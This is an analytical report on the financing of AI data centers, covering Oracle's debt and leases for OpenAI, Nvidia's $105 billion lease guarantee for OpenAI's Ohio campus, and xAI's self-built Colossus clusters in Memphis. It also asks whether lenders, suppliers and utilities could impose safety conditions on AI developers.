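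### How Oracle pays for its part

A lender that will not finance OpenAI may still finance Oracle, whose other businesses can repay the loan. Oracle borrows to build the data centers and recovers the money from OpenAI over time. *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026), a highly critical analysis of Oracle's debt, describes OpenAI as "essentially renting Oracle's investment-grade rating."

Oracle cannot pay for this construction out of its current earnings. In the fiscal year that ended in May 2026, its operations brought in $32.0 billion and it spent $55.7 billion on capital investment, mainly data centers, according to its annual report (Oracle 2026). It sold $43.0 billion of long-term notes and raised $5.0 billion from preferred stock. Its contracted future revenue rose that year from $138 billion to $638 billion. Dubitsky attributes about 45 percent of a later total of $664 billion, or roughly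 $300 billion, to OpenAI.

Leasing keeps some construction costs off Oracle's own budget but commits the company to long contracts. In a filing quoted by Oladimeji (2025), Oracle disclosed $248 billion of lease commitments that had not yet begun, nearly all for data centers and cloud capacity, with terms of 15 to 19 years. Developers and their lenders pay for the buildings upfront, often with what TechRepublic's *Oracle’s AI Data Center Funding Tests OCI Delivery Timelines* describes as multibillion-dollar project loans tied to new data centers.

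Customers also carry some of the cost. Oracle's co-chief executive, Clay Magouyrk, told investors that customers could bring their own chips so Oracle would not have to buy them, according to The Stack. Other customers pay in advance. Bank of America put the total value of both kinds of contract at $75 billion, Sherwood News reported. Oracle also uses vendor financing, which lets it receive equipment from a supplier and pay later.

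Investors who finance Oracle worry about OpenAI. In February 2026, Oracle announced plans to raise up to $50 billion during the year, and its shares rose about 2 percent in early trading. Later that day, Oracle posted that it was confident OpenAI could raise money and meet its commitments. The shares closed lower, and Fortune (2026) concluded that Oracle had reminded investors that the data centers were for OpenAI.

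Raising money became much more expensive for Oracle over the following months. In July the rating agency S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB-, one step above junk, according to Dubitsky. In its next sale, in November, Oracle raised about $10.0 billion from notes paying between 7.0 and 8.65 percent interest, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). The most expensive fixed-rate note it had sold in the previous fiscal year, a 40-year note, paid 6.85 percent. A general rise in interest rates may explain part of the difference. Oracle also raised $9.9 billion by selling shares at $116 each, about half their price at the end of May.

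On November 20, 2026, Oracle announced that it had "secured all the funding we need to fulfill our contract with OpenAI." It called the November sale its final capital raise for this round of investment and said that delivery did not depend on further talks with vendors. It added that any media reports to the contrary would be wrong, without saying which reports it expected. Oracle published the statement one minute after American stock markets closed (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*).

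The statement is good evidence that Oracle has arranged the money for construction, because a listed company that misleads investors risks lawsuits and penalties. It is weaker evidence that the arrangement will hold, because the plan relies on vendors to provide financing and on customers to supply hardware and pay in advance, as well as on Oracle's own borrowing. Oracle does not expect its operations to bring in more cash than it invests until the second half of fiscal 2028. It also did not promise that OpenAI would be able to pay its bills.

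### If OpenAI or Oracle fails

If OpenAI spread $300 billion evenly over five years, it would pay Oracle $5 billion a month. Oracle held $31.9 billion in cash and securities at the end of May 2026, enough to replace about six months of those payments. OpenAI's actual payments will start lower and grow as sites open, but Oracle will have paid much of the cost of each site before it opens.

Oracle could stop buying equipment for unfinished sites, but it would still owe rent. In its annual report, Oracle warned that a major customer's failure to pay could leave it "locked into multi-year commitments for excess data center space." Its leases also typically differ in length from its customers' contracts. If a 15-year lease and OpenAI's five-year contract started together, Oracle would owe ten years of rent after OpenAI's commitment ended. It would need OpenAI to renew or another customer to take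 the space.

OpenAI's ability to pay is uncertain. Its chief financial officer has reportedly expressed concern about paying for future compute, according to The Daily Upside. Some analysts estimated in the spring of 2026 that it could run out of cash by mid-2027, even after a $110 billion funding round. OpenAI can raise more money, and investors may fund a developer with fast-growing sales long before it makes a profit. But the risk of default has already lowered the price of loans that finance the data centers. Dubitsky cites reports that an $18 billion loan for a data center in New Mexico traded at 90 cents on the dollar, so a lender that sold its share at that price lost a tenth of its money.

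If Oracle failed, OpenAI could lose capacity even if it had paid every bill. The owners of a campus could end Oracle's lease for unpaid rent, and OpenAI would then need a new agreement with them or with whichever company replaced Oracle. The owners' lenders would have a strong reason to keep the machines running, since an empty data center earns nothing, so OpenAI would be more likely to face delays at sites under construction. In November 2026, Abilene was nearly finished, but Oracle's next large campus, in Shackelford County, Texas, had yet to receive Nvidia's newest systems.

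Oracle's dependence on OpenAI makes it a poor enforcer of safety conditions. If it cut OpenAI off and needed three months to find other customers, it would lose about $15 billion at the full contract rate while still paying rent and interest. Even in a severe compute shortage, few companies could take over several gigawatts at once. Microsoft would also lose billions by cutting OpenAI off, but it has far more income from other businesses. A threat by Oracle to cut OpenAI off would be credible only if Oracle placed enormous value on the safety condition.

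### Lenders' power to set a safety condition

Lenders probably changed what OpenAI did, which Microsoft is not known to have achieved with a safety demand. The lenders' refusal determined who would own the data centers and who would bear the loss if OpenAI could not pay. It did not stop OpenAI from getting compute, because OpenAI could replace a loan with a lease fairly quickly.

Leasing also made it harder for lenders to impose conditions on OpenAI. If OpenAI had borrowed to build a campus, a bank could have used the loan agreement to bind it directly to a safety requirement, such as completing certain tests before releasing a model. At a site like Abilene, the bank would have to impose the requirement on the owner of the buildings, the owner would have to put it in Oracle's lease, and Oracle would have to put it in OpenAI's contract. Any of these three companies could refuse if another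 bank offered a loan without the requirement.

Holders of Oracle's notes have even less influence because, like Anthropic's existing investors, they have already paid. They can sell the notes if they dislike OpenAI's conduct, but selling would affect Oracle only when it next needed to borrow.

Lenders also have much less to gain from safety than from ordinary caution about credit. Suppose a bank has lent $18 billion for a data center. It believes that each year there is a 1 percent chance of an AI accident so serious that OpenAI stops paying and the bank loses half its money. Its expected loss from such accidents is

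0.01 × 0.5 × $18 billion = $90 million a year

A safety measure that halved the chance of an accident would save the bank an expected $45 million a year. If the measure delayed a model and cost OpenAI $1 billion, OpenAI would rather pay the bank more interest. Another half a percentage point would bring the bank $90 million a year and cover its whole expected loss from accidents, without changing how OpenAI develops its models. If the bank instead sees a 10 percent chance each year that OpenAI will run out of money, its expected loss is $900 million, ten times as much, and it would watch OpenAI's finances most closely.

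None of the published terms of Stargate's financing concerns how OpenAI develops AI. The partners' announcements cover money, capacity and responsibility for operations. In its annual report, Oracle lists prepayments, credit analysis and monitoring as its protections against the risk of relying on a few large customers. It mentions there that some customers face "operating and regulatory risks", but it describes no safety standard that a customer must meet. Oracle discusses responsible AI elsewhere in the report, in connection with the AI products it offers.

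This evidence is limited because the contract between Oracle and OpenAI, the campus leases and the project loans are confidential. The contract may well let Oracle suspend service if OpenAI breaks the law or endangers Oracle's network, since cloud companies commonly reserve such rights. That could matter if a government banned a certain type of training. The agreements could also include a clause about dangerous capabilities or testing. But if OpenAI's safety record could cause Oracle to lose a contract worth about $300 billion or trigger early repayment of a large loan, Oracle's shareholders would have good reason to expect a warning. Oracle's discussion of customer risk doesn't include one, which makes such a clause less likely but doesn't rule it out.

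Lenders will have more chances to set conditions when Oracle refinances debt or when developers seek loans for new campuses. Oracle has promised to raise no more than $20 billion of new money from investors through fiscal 2030, but that limit excludes refinancing. At the end of May 2026, $5.7 billion of its long-term borrowing was due within a year. Vendor financing gives equipment makers some of the same power, because a supplier that lets Oracle pay later is both its creditor and the seller of the next generation of machines.

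## Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus

In August 2026, Nvidia promised to cover part of the loss if OpenAI stopped paying for a large data center campus in Ohio. Lenders and landlords had doubted that OpenAI could pay its bills, and a guarantee lets them rely on the guarantor's credit instead. Nvidia already designed the chips OpenAI needed, and it could now also withhold the credit OpenAI needed to lease a site for them.

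### The campus and its backers

The PORTS-Pike Technology Campus lies on and around a closed uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, southern Ohio. Nvidia (2026) announced on August 17 that SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build, own and operate data centers there and lease them to OpenAI for 20 years. The planned capacity is 8 IT-gigawatts, which counts only the power that reaches the computers. SB Energy and SoftBank intend to build at least 10 GW of new power generation to supply the data centers.

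Nvidia's guarantee covers the first 4.25 IT-gigawatts and caps its payments at $105 billion, with an option to support the remaining 3.75. In exchange, Nvidia becomes the exclusive supplier of AI compute at the campus. It is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, months after OpenAI and SoftBank invested $1 billion (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026, *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*).

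The first data center should open in 2028. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Route 23, Ohio*, put the contracted capacity at 8,024 megawatts and the last phase in 2032. Local officials were still bargaining with SB Energy in November 2026. Pike County (2026) proposed that the company pay $1.5 billion in return for a 15-year property tax exemption on each of up to 17 buildings.

Nvidia explained in *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* that some AI developers are growing faster than their balance sheets and credit histories can support. Even with plenty of customers, they may be unable to get a long lease on their own credit. OpenAI was evidently in this position, since SB Energy agreed to sign the lease "if and only if" Nvidia provided the guarantee.

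In July, Nvidia was discussing a guarantee of about $250 billion (Wang, 2026, *Nvidia weighs US$250B backstop for OpenAI's Ohio data center*). By August 14 the figure had fallen below $120 billion (Fortune, 2026), and the companies settled on $105 billion. State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) attributes the cut to investors' concerns about the risk. Part of the cut may also reflect a smaller project. If the July figure covered all 8 IT-gigawatts, it came to about $31 billion per gigawatt, compared with about $25 billion under the final cap. Nvidia's shareholders, who were concerned about Nvidia's money, therefore seem to have changed the terms on which OpenAI got its campus.

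### From a missed payment to a payout

Nvidia's promise is a residual value guarantee, which covers the shortfall if an asset turns out to be worth less than an agreed amount. Car leases often include one, with a guarantor paying the difference if the car sells for less than its expected value when the lease ends. In Ohio, the guarantee covers the land, the power supply and the "shell," meaning the building without its computers, but not the chips.

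Nvidia (2026) published the standard contract with its quarterly report of August 26, after blacking out many of the figures. There is a separate guarantee for each lease, and together they cover nine phases of construction. A default would lead to a payout in these steps:

1. SB Energy finishes a data center and OpenAI's lease begins. Nvidia does not have to cover a loss in the building's value until it is ready for service, so SB Energy and its lenders bear most of the construction risk.
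2. OpenAI becomes insolvent or fails to pay what it owes under the lease. SB Energy must tell Nvidia about the default, and Nvidia may pay the bills to keep the lease alive, but it does not have to.
3. If SB Energy has the right to end the lease and intends to do so, it sends Nvidia a formal notice. Nvidia checks that the conditions for a payout exist, and pays certain costs while it does so.
4. Nvidia chooses what happens next. It can take over the lease or name another company to do so, have SB Energy look for a new tenant, have SB Energy put the site up for sale, or let the lease end. It can also put off the choice for up to a year if it pays certain costs in the meantime.
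5. Nvidia pays the shortfall between the guaranteed minimum value and what SB Energy recovers from a new lease or a sale. If Nvidia or a company it names takes over the lease, it owes no such shortfall.

The tenant on each lease is an affiliate of OpenAI, and OpenAI appears to have guaranteed the affiliate's obligations. SB Energy must also try to collect on that guarantee and claim on the tenant's insurance. Anything it collects reduces Nvidia's liability.

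Under the published contract, reletting and selling the campus are options for Nvidia to choose from. Nvidia can pick whichever it expects to cost least, which gives it a large say in who uses the campus after OpenAI. *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI's rent. It is backing the buildings* (Dina, 2026) instead described a fixed order in which SB Energy must try to find a new tenant at the same price, then try to sell, before Nvidia pays what remains.

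Suppose one data center has a guaranteed minimum value of $10 billion when OpenAI defaults. If a new tenant signs a lease worth $10 billion, Nvidia owes nothing. If the best available lease is worth $7 billion, Nvidia pays $3 billion. If nobody rents the building and it sells for $4 billion, Nvidia pays $6 billion. The real calculation may differ, because Nvidia blacked out the formula and the schedule of guaranteed values.

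OpenAI has promised to repay whatever Nvidia pays under the guarantee. State of AI pointed out that this promise is worth least when Nvidia needs it, because Nvidia pays only if OpenAI is insolvent or has stopped paying. If an insolvent OpenAI could repay 20 cents on the dollar, Nvidia would recover $600 million of a $3 billion payment and lose $2.4 billion.

The larger danger is that if OpenAI defaulted, it would probably default on all the leases at once. If that happened soon after the last of the nine phases opened, the guaranteed values might still be close to $105 billion. Nvidia would owe $31.5 billion if SB Energy recovered 70 percent of that, and $63 billion if it recovered 40 percent. Recoveries could well be poor, because the failure of a leading AI developer would probably coincide with weak demand for data centers. Nvidia says many kinds of customers can use its chips, so another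 cloud company, AI developer or business could take the space. Finding a new tenant is plausible for one building, but State of AI found no case in which an AI campus of several gigawatts had needed one.

Nvidia could afford a large payout. It earned $59.7 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2026 and held $56.6 billion in cash and debt securities. Still, its earlier guarantees for the leases of smaller cloud companies totaled at most $3.5 billion, so the Ohio deal increased its maximum exposure about 30-fold. The risk should shrink as OpenAI pays its rent. The guarantee ends early if OpenAI reaches an agreed credit rating or replaces it with a bank guarantee or similar security.

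### Rent and exclusivity

Nvidia has guaranteed some of OpenAI's rent after a default, but has not promised to pay OpenAI's rent for 20 years. The company reported in a filing that its support covers "defined portions of lease and power payments." OpenAI normally pays the rent, and Nvidia generally owes nothing for missed bills until the default leads to a formal trigger. SB Energy then draws on OpenAI's security deposit and a reserve account before Nvidia pays some of the costs that fall due under the lease. State of AI reported in its headline that Nvidia has guaranteed the rent, while Dina reported that it has not.

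Accounts also differ on exclusivity. Dina reported that Nvidia would be the only chip provider for the first half of the site. Nvidia's announcement and quarterly report both describe exclusivity across the campus, "subject to limited exceptions" that Nvidia did not list. The published contract is narrower. It requires exclusive use of Nvidia's technology in the premises that each guarantee covers, and the guarantees signed so far cover only the first 4.25 IT-gigawatts. The quarterly report is the best evidence that the companies agreed on exclusivity for the whole campus, since a false statement to regulators could expose Nvidia to lawsuits. But any clause that covers the second half must be in another agreement.

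Exclusivity lasts at least 20 years from the start of each lease, so it may outlast the guarantee. It is unclear what happens to it if OpenAI's credit improves and the guarantee ends early. Nvidia expects each generation of its systems in the first half to contain about 1.5 million GPUs and bring in $150 billion to $200 billion. At Nvidia's recent gross margin of 75 percent, one generation would earn it $112 billion to $150 billion before overheads, more than the cap on the guarantee.

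Nvidia could presumably have earned some of that profit without the guarantee, because it was short of supply in August 2026 and could have sold many of the same chips to other customers. The more certain benefit is that its competitors can't sell to the campus. Futurum's *NVIDIA’s Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI’s Ohio Data Center* notes that the deal closes the largest campus in OpenAI's pipeline to AMD and Broadcom. OpenAI's own chip is also excluded unless it falls under one of the exceptions.

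### The charge of circular financing

Critics of such deals worry about circular financing, in which a supplier puts money or credit into its customers, who use it to buy the supplier's products. The supplier's sales then look like evidence of strong demand, though some would not have happened without its help. If the customers fail, the supplier loses both the money it put in and its future sales to them.

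Nvidia denied the accusation about Ohio: "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." It said the guarantee secures scarce land and power, much as it reserves scarce parts years in advance. State of AI objected that what matters is whose credit made the lease possible, and that SB Energy needed Nvidia's.

Nvidia pays nothing under the guarantee as long as OpenAI pays its bills, so the arrangement is not circular in the narrow sense of Nvidia paying for its own sales. But it does make future sales depend on Nvidia's willingness to bear the risk that its customer fails. An order from a customer that could have leased the site without a guarantee would be better evidence of independent demand.

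Another of Nvidia's arrangements fits the charge more closely. Nvidia sells equipment to some cloud companies and promises to buy computing services from them if they can't find enough other customers. These promises totaled $36 billion in July 2026. Nvidia also held $99 billion of equity investments, some in companies that develop AI models. A Saxo analysis reported by Edwards (2026), in *Nvidia’s massive future spending commitments ‘make the company’s risk profile more complex’*, found that Nvidia's commitments had made its risks harder to judge.

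The dispute matters for leverage because a supplier that has guaranteed its customer's debts has more to lose from a confrontation. If Nvidia refused to sell OpenAI chips for Ohio, OpenAI would still owe rent on buildings that earned nothing. If this raised the chance of default by 10 percentage points, and a default would cost Nvidia $30 billion, the guarantee would add $3 billion to the expected cost of refusing, on top of the lost sales. Exclusivity gives Nvidia more power over OpenAI at the campus, because OpenAI can't turn to another chip supplier there, but the guarantee makes Nvidia less willing to use that power.

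### Google's support for Anthropic

In June 2026, Google reportedly took on a similar role for Anthropic, under which it was to back about $35 billion of leases on its TPUs, a third of Nvidia's cap. The arrangement also involved Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. Chips lose their value within a few years, while a site with a good power supply can host several generations of them. A guarantor of chip leases therefore bears the risk for less time, but has less to resell if the customer defaults late in the lease.

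Google might find it easier than Nvidia to enforce a condition. If Anthropic lost its TPUs, Google could probably put them to use quickly, because it trains and runs its own large models and rents out computing power. In the test of a credible threat, M, the time needed to find another use for the capacity, would therefore be very short. A damaging dispute would still cost Google money, though, because it owns a stake in Anthropic.

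In both cases the chip designer profits from selling the chips as well as from any fee for the guarantee, so it can accept a risk that a bank would refuse. The guarantee helps a developer overcome ordinary lenders' caution, but makes the developer more dependent on a company that already supplies its most important input.

### Control of the campus

The Ohio lease may be a step toward OpenAI controlling its own infrastructure. SB Energy will run the buildings, but Nvidia wrote that OpenAI will "build and operate" the computing system inside them. No cloud company is due to control OpenAI's access to its machines there. At Abilene, by contrast, Oracle runs the machines and could technically lock OpenAI out within hours. OpenAI also owns part of its Ohio landlord, and a 20-year lease gives it a more secure hold on the site than a five-year cloud contract would.

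The deal can equally be seen as completing OpenAI's shift from owning data centers to renting them. SB Energy will own the campus, and OpenAI will owe rent for 20 years, compared with its five-year commitment to Oracle. OpenAI can't freely change its chip supplier there, and it needed another company's credit to get the lease.

An outside company has more leverage over an AI developer if it controls the machines than if it owns the buildings. A landlord normally needs a breach of the lease to evict a tenant, and in Ohio SB Energy can't end the lease over a default until it has notified Nvidia and given it time to step in. SB Energy could cut the power much sooner, but it would risk a claim for damages from its only tenant at the campus. OpenAI has therefore removed the party best placed to interrupt its work quickly, the cloud company. Nvidia has taken on part of a lender's role by accepting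 the risk that OpenAI will not pay.

OpenAI's control is still incomplete because the chips need financing. State of AI cites reports that Nvidia held separate talks about as much as $350 billion in financing for them. In August, Nvidia also signed preliminary agreements with firms including Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure. If Nvidia or one of these firms owned the chips and leased them to OpenAI, the owner might be able to take them back after a breach. The guarantee already lets Nvidia enter the premises, after giving notice and subject to OpenAI's rights under its lease, to inspect, repossess or remove any equipment that Nvidia owns.

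### What a guarantor could demand

Nvidia had leverage over OpenAI before it signed, because SB Energy would not lease the campus without the guarantee and few other companies could have offered $105 billion of credit support. Nvidia could have asked OpenAI to let outside experts test its models before release, or to report serious incidents. Unlike a cloud company that cuts off a working service, Nvidia would have lost no existing revenue by declining to sign.

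Nvidia would have had difficulty putting a safety condition in the guarantee itself. SB Energy's lenders value the guarantee because Nvidia must pay even if OpenAI behaves badly. If the guarantee lapsed when OpenAI skipped a safety test, the lenders could lose that protection, and they might refuse to lend. Nvidia could instead put the condition in its own agreement with OpenAI. If OpenAI broke the condition, Nvidia could charge a higher fee, demand more collateral or decline to support the next phase, while SB Energy and its lenders remained protected.

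Besides exclusivity, Nvidia required OpenAI to promise repayment and obtained the right to step in before SB Energy ends the lease. SB Energy and OpenAI also need Nvidia's written consent to change the lease or the campus's power supply agreements. Nvidia could therefore block them from later adding a safety requirement to the lease.

The published part of the contract sets no conditions on how OpenAI trains, tests or releases its models. The redacted passages are unlikely to contain an important condition of this kind, because securities rules let a company withhold only terms that are not material to investors. Any safety condition is most likely to be in a separate, unpublished letter agreement containing the promises Nvidia received in return for the guarantee. In its announcement and its account of why it made the deal, Nvidia mentioned exclusivity, revenue and the long life of the site,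 but not safety. It would have had little reason to leave out a safety commitment, which might have answered some of its critics.

Nvidia can still set conditions on the second half of the campus, since it alone decides whether to extend its support. If the second half brought in revenue at the rate Nvidia expects from the first, one generation of systems for another 3.75 IT-gigawatts would bring in $132 billion to $176 billion. Nvidia would lose some of that revenue if it refused, though during a shortage it could sell many of the chips to other customers. OpenAI may also come to need the guarantee less, because it could lease the remaining buildings on its own credit if it earns a satisfactory credit rating before SB Energy finances them.

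## xAI's Colossus: a developer that built its own clusters

Elon Musk founded xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, in 2023, and it became part of SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, in February 2026. Since 2024, xAI has built a cluster called Colossus by filling three industrial buildings in and around Memphis, Tennessee, with Nvidia chips, powered mostly by gas turbines. No cloud company can lock xAI out of Colossus, whereas Oracle could lock OpenAI out of Abilene. But xAI still needs chips, money and government permits, so its suppliers, investors and regulators may still have some of the leverage that cloud companies lost.

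### From an appliance factory to a gigawatt

xAI's lease on an empty Electrolux appliance factory in southwest Memphis began on March 22, 2024. By late July, 122 days later, xAI had installed 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs there, and it doubled that number in about 92 more days, according to *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, Measured AI's profile of the project. Epoch AI dates the first 100,000 chips to early September and the equivalent of 200,000 to February 2025, so the full cluster may have come into use more slowly than xAI's figures suggest. Colossus 1 now holds more than 220,000 GPUs, which draw over 300 megawatts (MW).

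xAI bought a warehouse of about a million square feet for Colossus 2 in early 2025, paying $79.9 million for the building and two neighboring sites. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) puts the construction time of the first cluster there at 91 days. That count must start well after the purchase, since Epoch AI believes the cluster came online around October. It had about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors, and xAI added 110,000 of the newer GB300s in another 64 days. In early 2026 xAI opened a third building across the road, in Southaven, Mississippi, which some accounts call Colossus 3.

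Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates the growth of the site from satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures:

| Date | Power for computing | Estimated cost, including chips |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 239 MW | $9.1 billion |
| April 2026 | 490 MW | $18.6 billion |
| June 2026 | 946 MW | $35.8 billion |
| Early 2027 (projected) | 1,531 MW | $58.0 billion |

Epoch AI puts the whole Memphis campus at 1.29 GW and $48.7 billion, according to *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026). That leaves roughly 0.34 GW and $13 billion for Colossus 1.

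Musk announced milestones before xAI reached them. On January 17, 2026, he called Colossus 2 the world's first gigawatt training cluster, when Epoch AI still estimated it at 239 MW. The site came close to a gigawatt in June. In November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked it second, behind the campus Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, and ahead of Abilene.

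SpaceX itself reported a higher figure of 1.7 GW of "nameplate" capacity on September 30, 2026, up from 1.4 GW in June, and its chief financial officer expected 2.5 to 3 GW by the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026). Nameplate capacity is a rated maximum, so it may include equipment that Epoch AI leaves out. Morales (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* that adding those 660,000 GPUs would bring the total to about 1.44 million, which implies about 780,000 in September.

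### Why xAI could build so quickly

xAI saved time by moving into buildings that already stood. SpaceX says a new 100 MW data center on an empty site normally takes about two years. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, counted about six months from the purchase of the warehouse to the installation of 200 MW of cooling. Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI had needed 15 months for a similar amount.

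xAI also didn't wait for the electric grid. It rented gas turbines, many of them mounted on trailers, and placed them near the data centers. Training makes the chips' demand for power jump by tens of megawatts within a second, which can destabilize a generator, so xAI installed large Tesla batteries to smooth the load.

xAI bought its chips directly from suppliers, in individual orders. It could order as soon as it had a building, power and money, whereas a developer that rents from a cloud company has to wait for that company to install the chips.

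By SpaceX's figures, Colossus 2 cost about $2.7 million per megawatt to build, compared with an industry benchmark of $12.3 million. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that SpaceX later removed the disclosure, so the figure deserves some caution. Even at twice that cost, construction was a small part of the total. Epoch AI's June estimate comes to about $38 million per megawatt with chips included. xAI took over the stages of production that cost least and take longest, but kept buying the chips, the most expensive part, from Nvidia.

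### Who paid, and who could refuse

xAI could not have paid for this from its own sales. In 2025 SpaceX's AI segment, which covers xAI and the social network X, had revenue of $3.2 billion, spent $12.7 billion on capital investment and made an operating loss of $6.4 billion. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that Nvidia had allocated chips to xAI for Colossus 2, but xAI still had to raise the money to buy them. Investors could have stopped or delayed the project then by staying away.

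xAI raised $20 billion in a share sale that closed in January 2026. Tesla, Musk's car company, bought $2 billion of the shares (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*). SpaceX had agreed to invest $2 billion in an earlier round, The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025. Gulf funds also took part in xAI's rounds. Because Musk ran both Tesla and SpaceX, a refusal by the other investors would have hurt xAI less than a developer without such affiliated companies.

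xAI also raised money by financing the chips themselves. Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm, raised a $5.4 billion fund to buy Nvidia processors and lease them to xAI. Apollo supplied $3.5 billion, and Nvidia was also a backer. Measured AI found that SpaceX treats these leases as borrowing, with about $9.0 billion outstanding at the end of March 2026. If xAI stopped paying, the lessor could presumably take the chips back, which gives Valor a faster remedy than an ordinary shareholder has. But Valor is unlikely to pressure Musk, because its founder, Antonio Gracias, has sat on SpaceX's board for more than 15 years.

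SpaceX bought xAI on February 2, 2026, in a deal that valued xAI at about $250 billion and the combined company at $1.25 trillion. Measured AI puts the deal at $125 billion, but it also lists 443 million SpaceX shares as payment. Those shares would be worth about $233 billion at the $526.59 a share that Bloomberg reported for the deal, so the $250 billion valuation is more plausible.

Before the merger, investors who disliked xAI's finances or conduct could decline to fund it without giving up any other investment. Now anyone who invests in SpaceX for its rockets or Starlink, its satellite internet service, also funds Colossus. In March 2026, banks led by Goldman Sachs lent SpaceX $20 billion to refinance the old debts of X and xAI. The loan was unsecured, so the banks relied on SpaceX as a whole for repayment instead of on xAI's property. SpaceX's share listing in June raised about $86 billion,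 partly to repay that loan, and a sale of notes raised another $25 billion. Bavto (2026) put SpaceX's cash and marketable securities at $100 billion in mid-2026.

Other shareholders can't easily redirect the money. Musk's Class B shares carry ten votes each, and Class B holders elect a majority of the board. SpaceX told investors that Musk would be able to decide any matter that needs shareholder approval.

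The merger has not permanently freed xAI from investors. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that SpaceX spent $19.6 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, $100 billion would last about five quarters without any other income. SpaceX does have other income, including rent from rival developers that use Colossus, but analysts expect its capital investment to reach $197.4 billion in 2028 and its debt to reach $350 billion in 2029. Bond buyers will therefore have many chances to refuse to lend. But a lender that objected to Grok's safety record would have to turn down a loan to the whole company, and its refusal would be effective only if most other lenders also refused.

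### The suppliers xAI still needs

Cloud companies are the main group that xAI bypassed, though not completely. SpaceX still rents some compute for its AI business under multi-year contracts that it can't cancel. It warned investors that losing a provider could cause interruptions, delays and the expense of adapting its products to a new one. However, it can use its own sites for its largest training runs.

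xAI also began with a landlord. It leased the Colossus 1 building for two years and bought it, with 217 acres, for $185 million in May 2026. It owns the other two buildings.

xAI still buys some of Colossus 1's power from Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), a city-owned utility that buys its electricity from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation. TVA's board has to approve any supply above 100 MW. It approved 150 MW in November 2024 and up to 150 MW more in February 2026, each time on condition that xAI reduce its use when the grid is under strain. MLGW's chief executive had refused to support the first 150 MW without "an aggressive demand response program." The utility can order xAI to cut its demand by 50 to 80 percent, sometimes on five minutes' notice, for 24 to 96 hours a year. If xAI doesn't comply, it faces financial penalties and can ultimately lose its supply.

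These terms protect the grid and are unrelated to what xAI trains, but they show that a supplier can attach a condition to a developer's compute and get it accepted. The utilities asked for the condition before they connected the power, when xAI needed their approval and they had no revenue from xAI to lose. The condition was also easy to meet, because xAI could switch to its batteries and turbines when its grid power was cut.

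Colossus 2 and the Southaven building are not subject to the condition because they run entirely on gas turbines. MLGW supplies the Colossus 2 site with only about half a megawatt. xAI discussed a connection of 260 MW or more but never filed a final request. It now depends on a turbine supplier, Solaris Energy Infrastructure, instead of the utility. A joint venture owned 50.1 percent by Solaris and 49.9 percent by xAI owns the turbines for the permanent Southaven plant and rents them to xAI. Solaris would find it hard to use this position against xAI because it also depends heavily on xAI, which accounted for 67 percent of its orders in September 2025. SpaceX has since agreed to buy its own mobile turbines for about $2.0 billion.

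Nvidia remains the supplier best placed to refuse an order from SpaceX. It designed every accelerator installed at Colossus so far, and SpaceX has no long-term contract with its chip suppliers, so Nvidia could decline the next order without breaching a contract. The chips already in Memphis would keep working, so a refusal would slow xAI's growth but not stop a training run in progress. If Nvidia had refused to supply the 660,000 GPUs that SpaceX planned to add in late 2026, SpaceX would have ended the year with about 54 percent of the GPUs it wanted. Musk plans to make his own chips, but SpaceX still expects to buy much of its hardware from other companies.

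Such a threat would also be fairly credible, since Nvidia could have sold the chips elsewhere during the 2026 shortage. Nvidia also has less at stake in xAI's survival than in OpenAI's because of the Ohio guarantee. SpaceX warns in its filing that suppliers may raise prices, demand prepayment, deliver late or favor competitors. It does not mention a supplier refusing to sell because of how xAI trains or tests its models.

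xAI also gets its water from a public body. When xAI arrived, MLGW persuaded it to buy metered city water instead of drilling its own wells. The water comes from the aquifer that supplies the region's drinking water. By June 2026 the data centers were using more than 800,000 gallons a day, according to the advocacy group Protect Our Aquifer. xAI promised to build a plant that would clean wastewater for cooling. It broke ground in October 2025 but had stopped work by April 2026, as Musk wanted to finish Colossus 2 first. MLGW kept supplying water, so xAI could postpone the plant without losing capacity.

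### Courts and the gas turbines

The turbines made xAI independent of the grid but exposed it to air pollution law. In early 2025, xAI ran up to about 35 temporary turbines at Colossus 1, most of them without permits. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit law firm, demanded that it stop. xAI began removing the temporary turbines around May, as grid power arrived, and later kept 15 turbines under a permit that limits their emissions.

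For Colossus 2, xAI located the power plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where in mid-2025 it bought a former Duke Energy plant less than a mile from the third data center. Mississippi's environmental agency decided in July 2025 that turbines on trailers were "mobile sources" and needed no permit if they stayed for less than 12 months. Epoch AI suggests that xAI may have chosen Mississippi to get approval faster. The state also exempted xAI's computing equipment from sales tax, and local authorities forgave two-thirds of the gas plant's taxes. Tennessee had given xAI no tax break. A developer can thus choose between governments, as it does between chip suppliers or lenders, if a neighboring one offers better terms.

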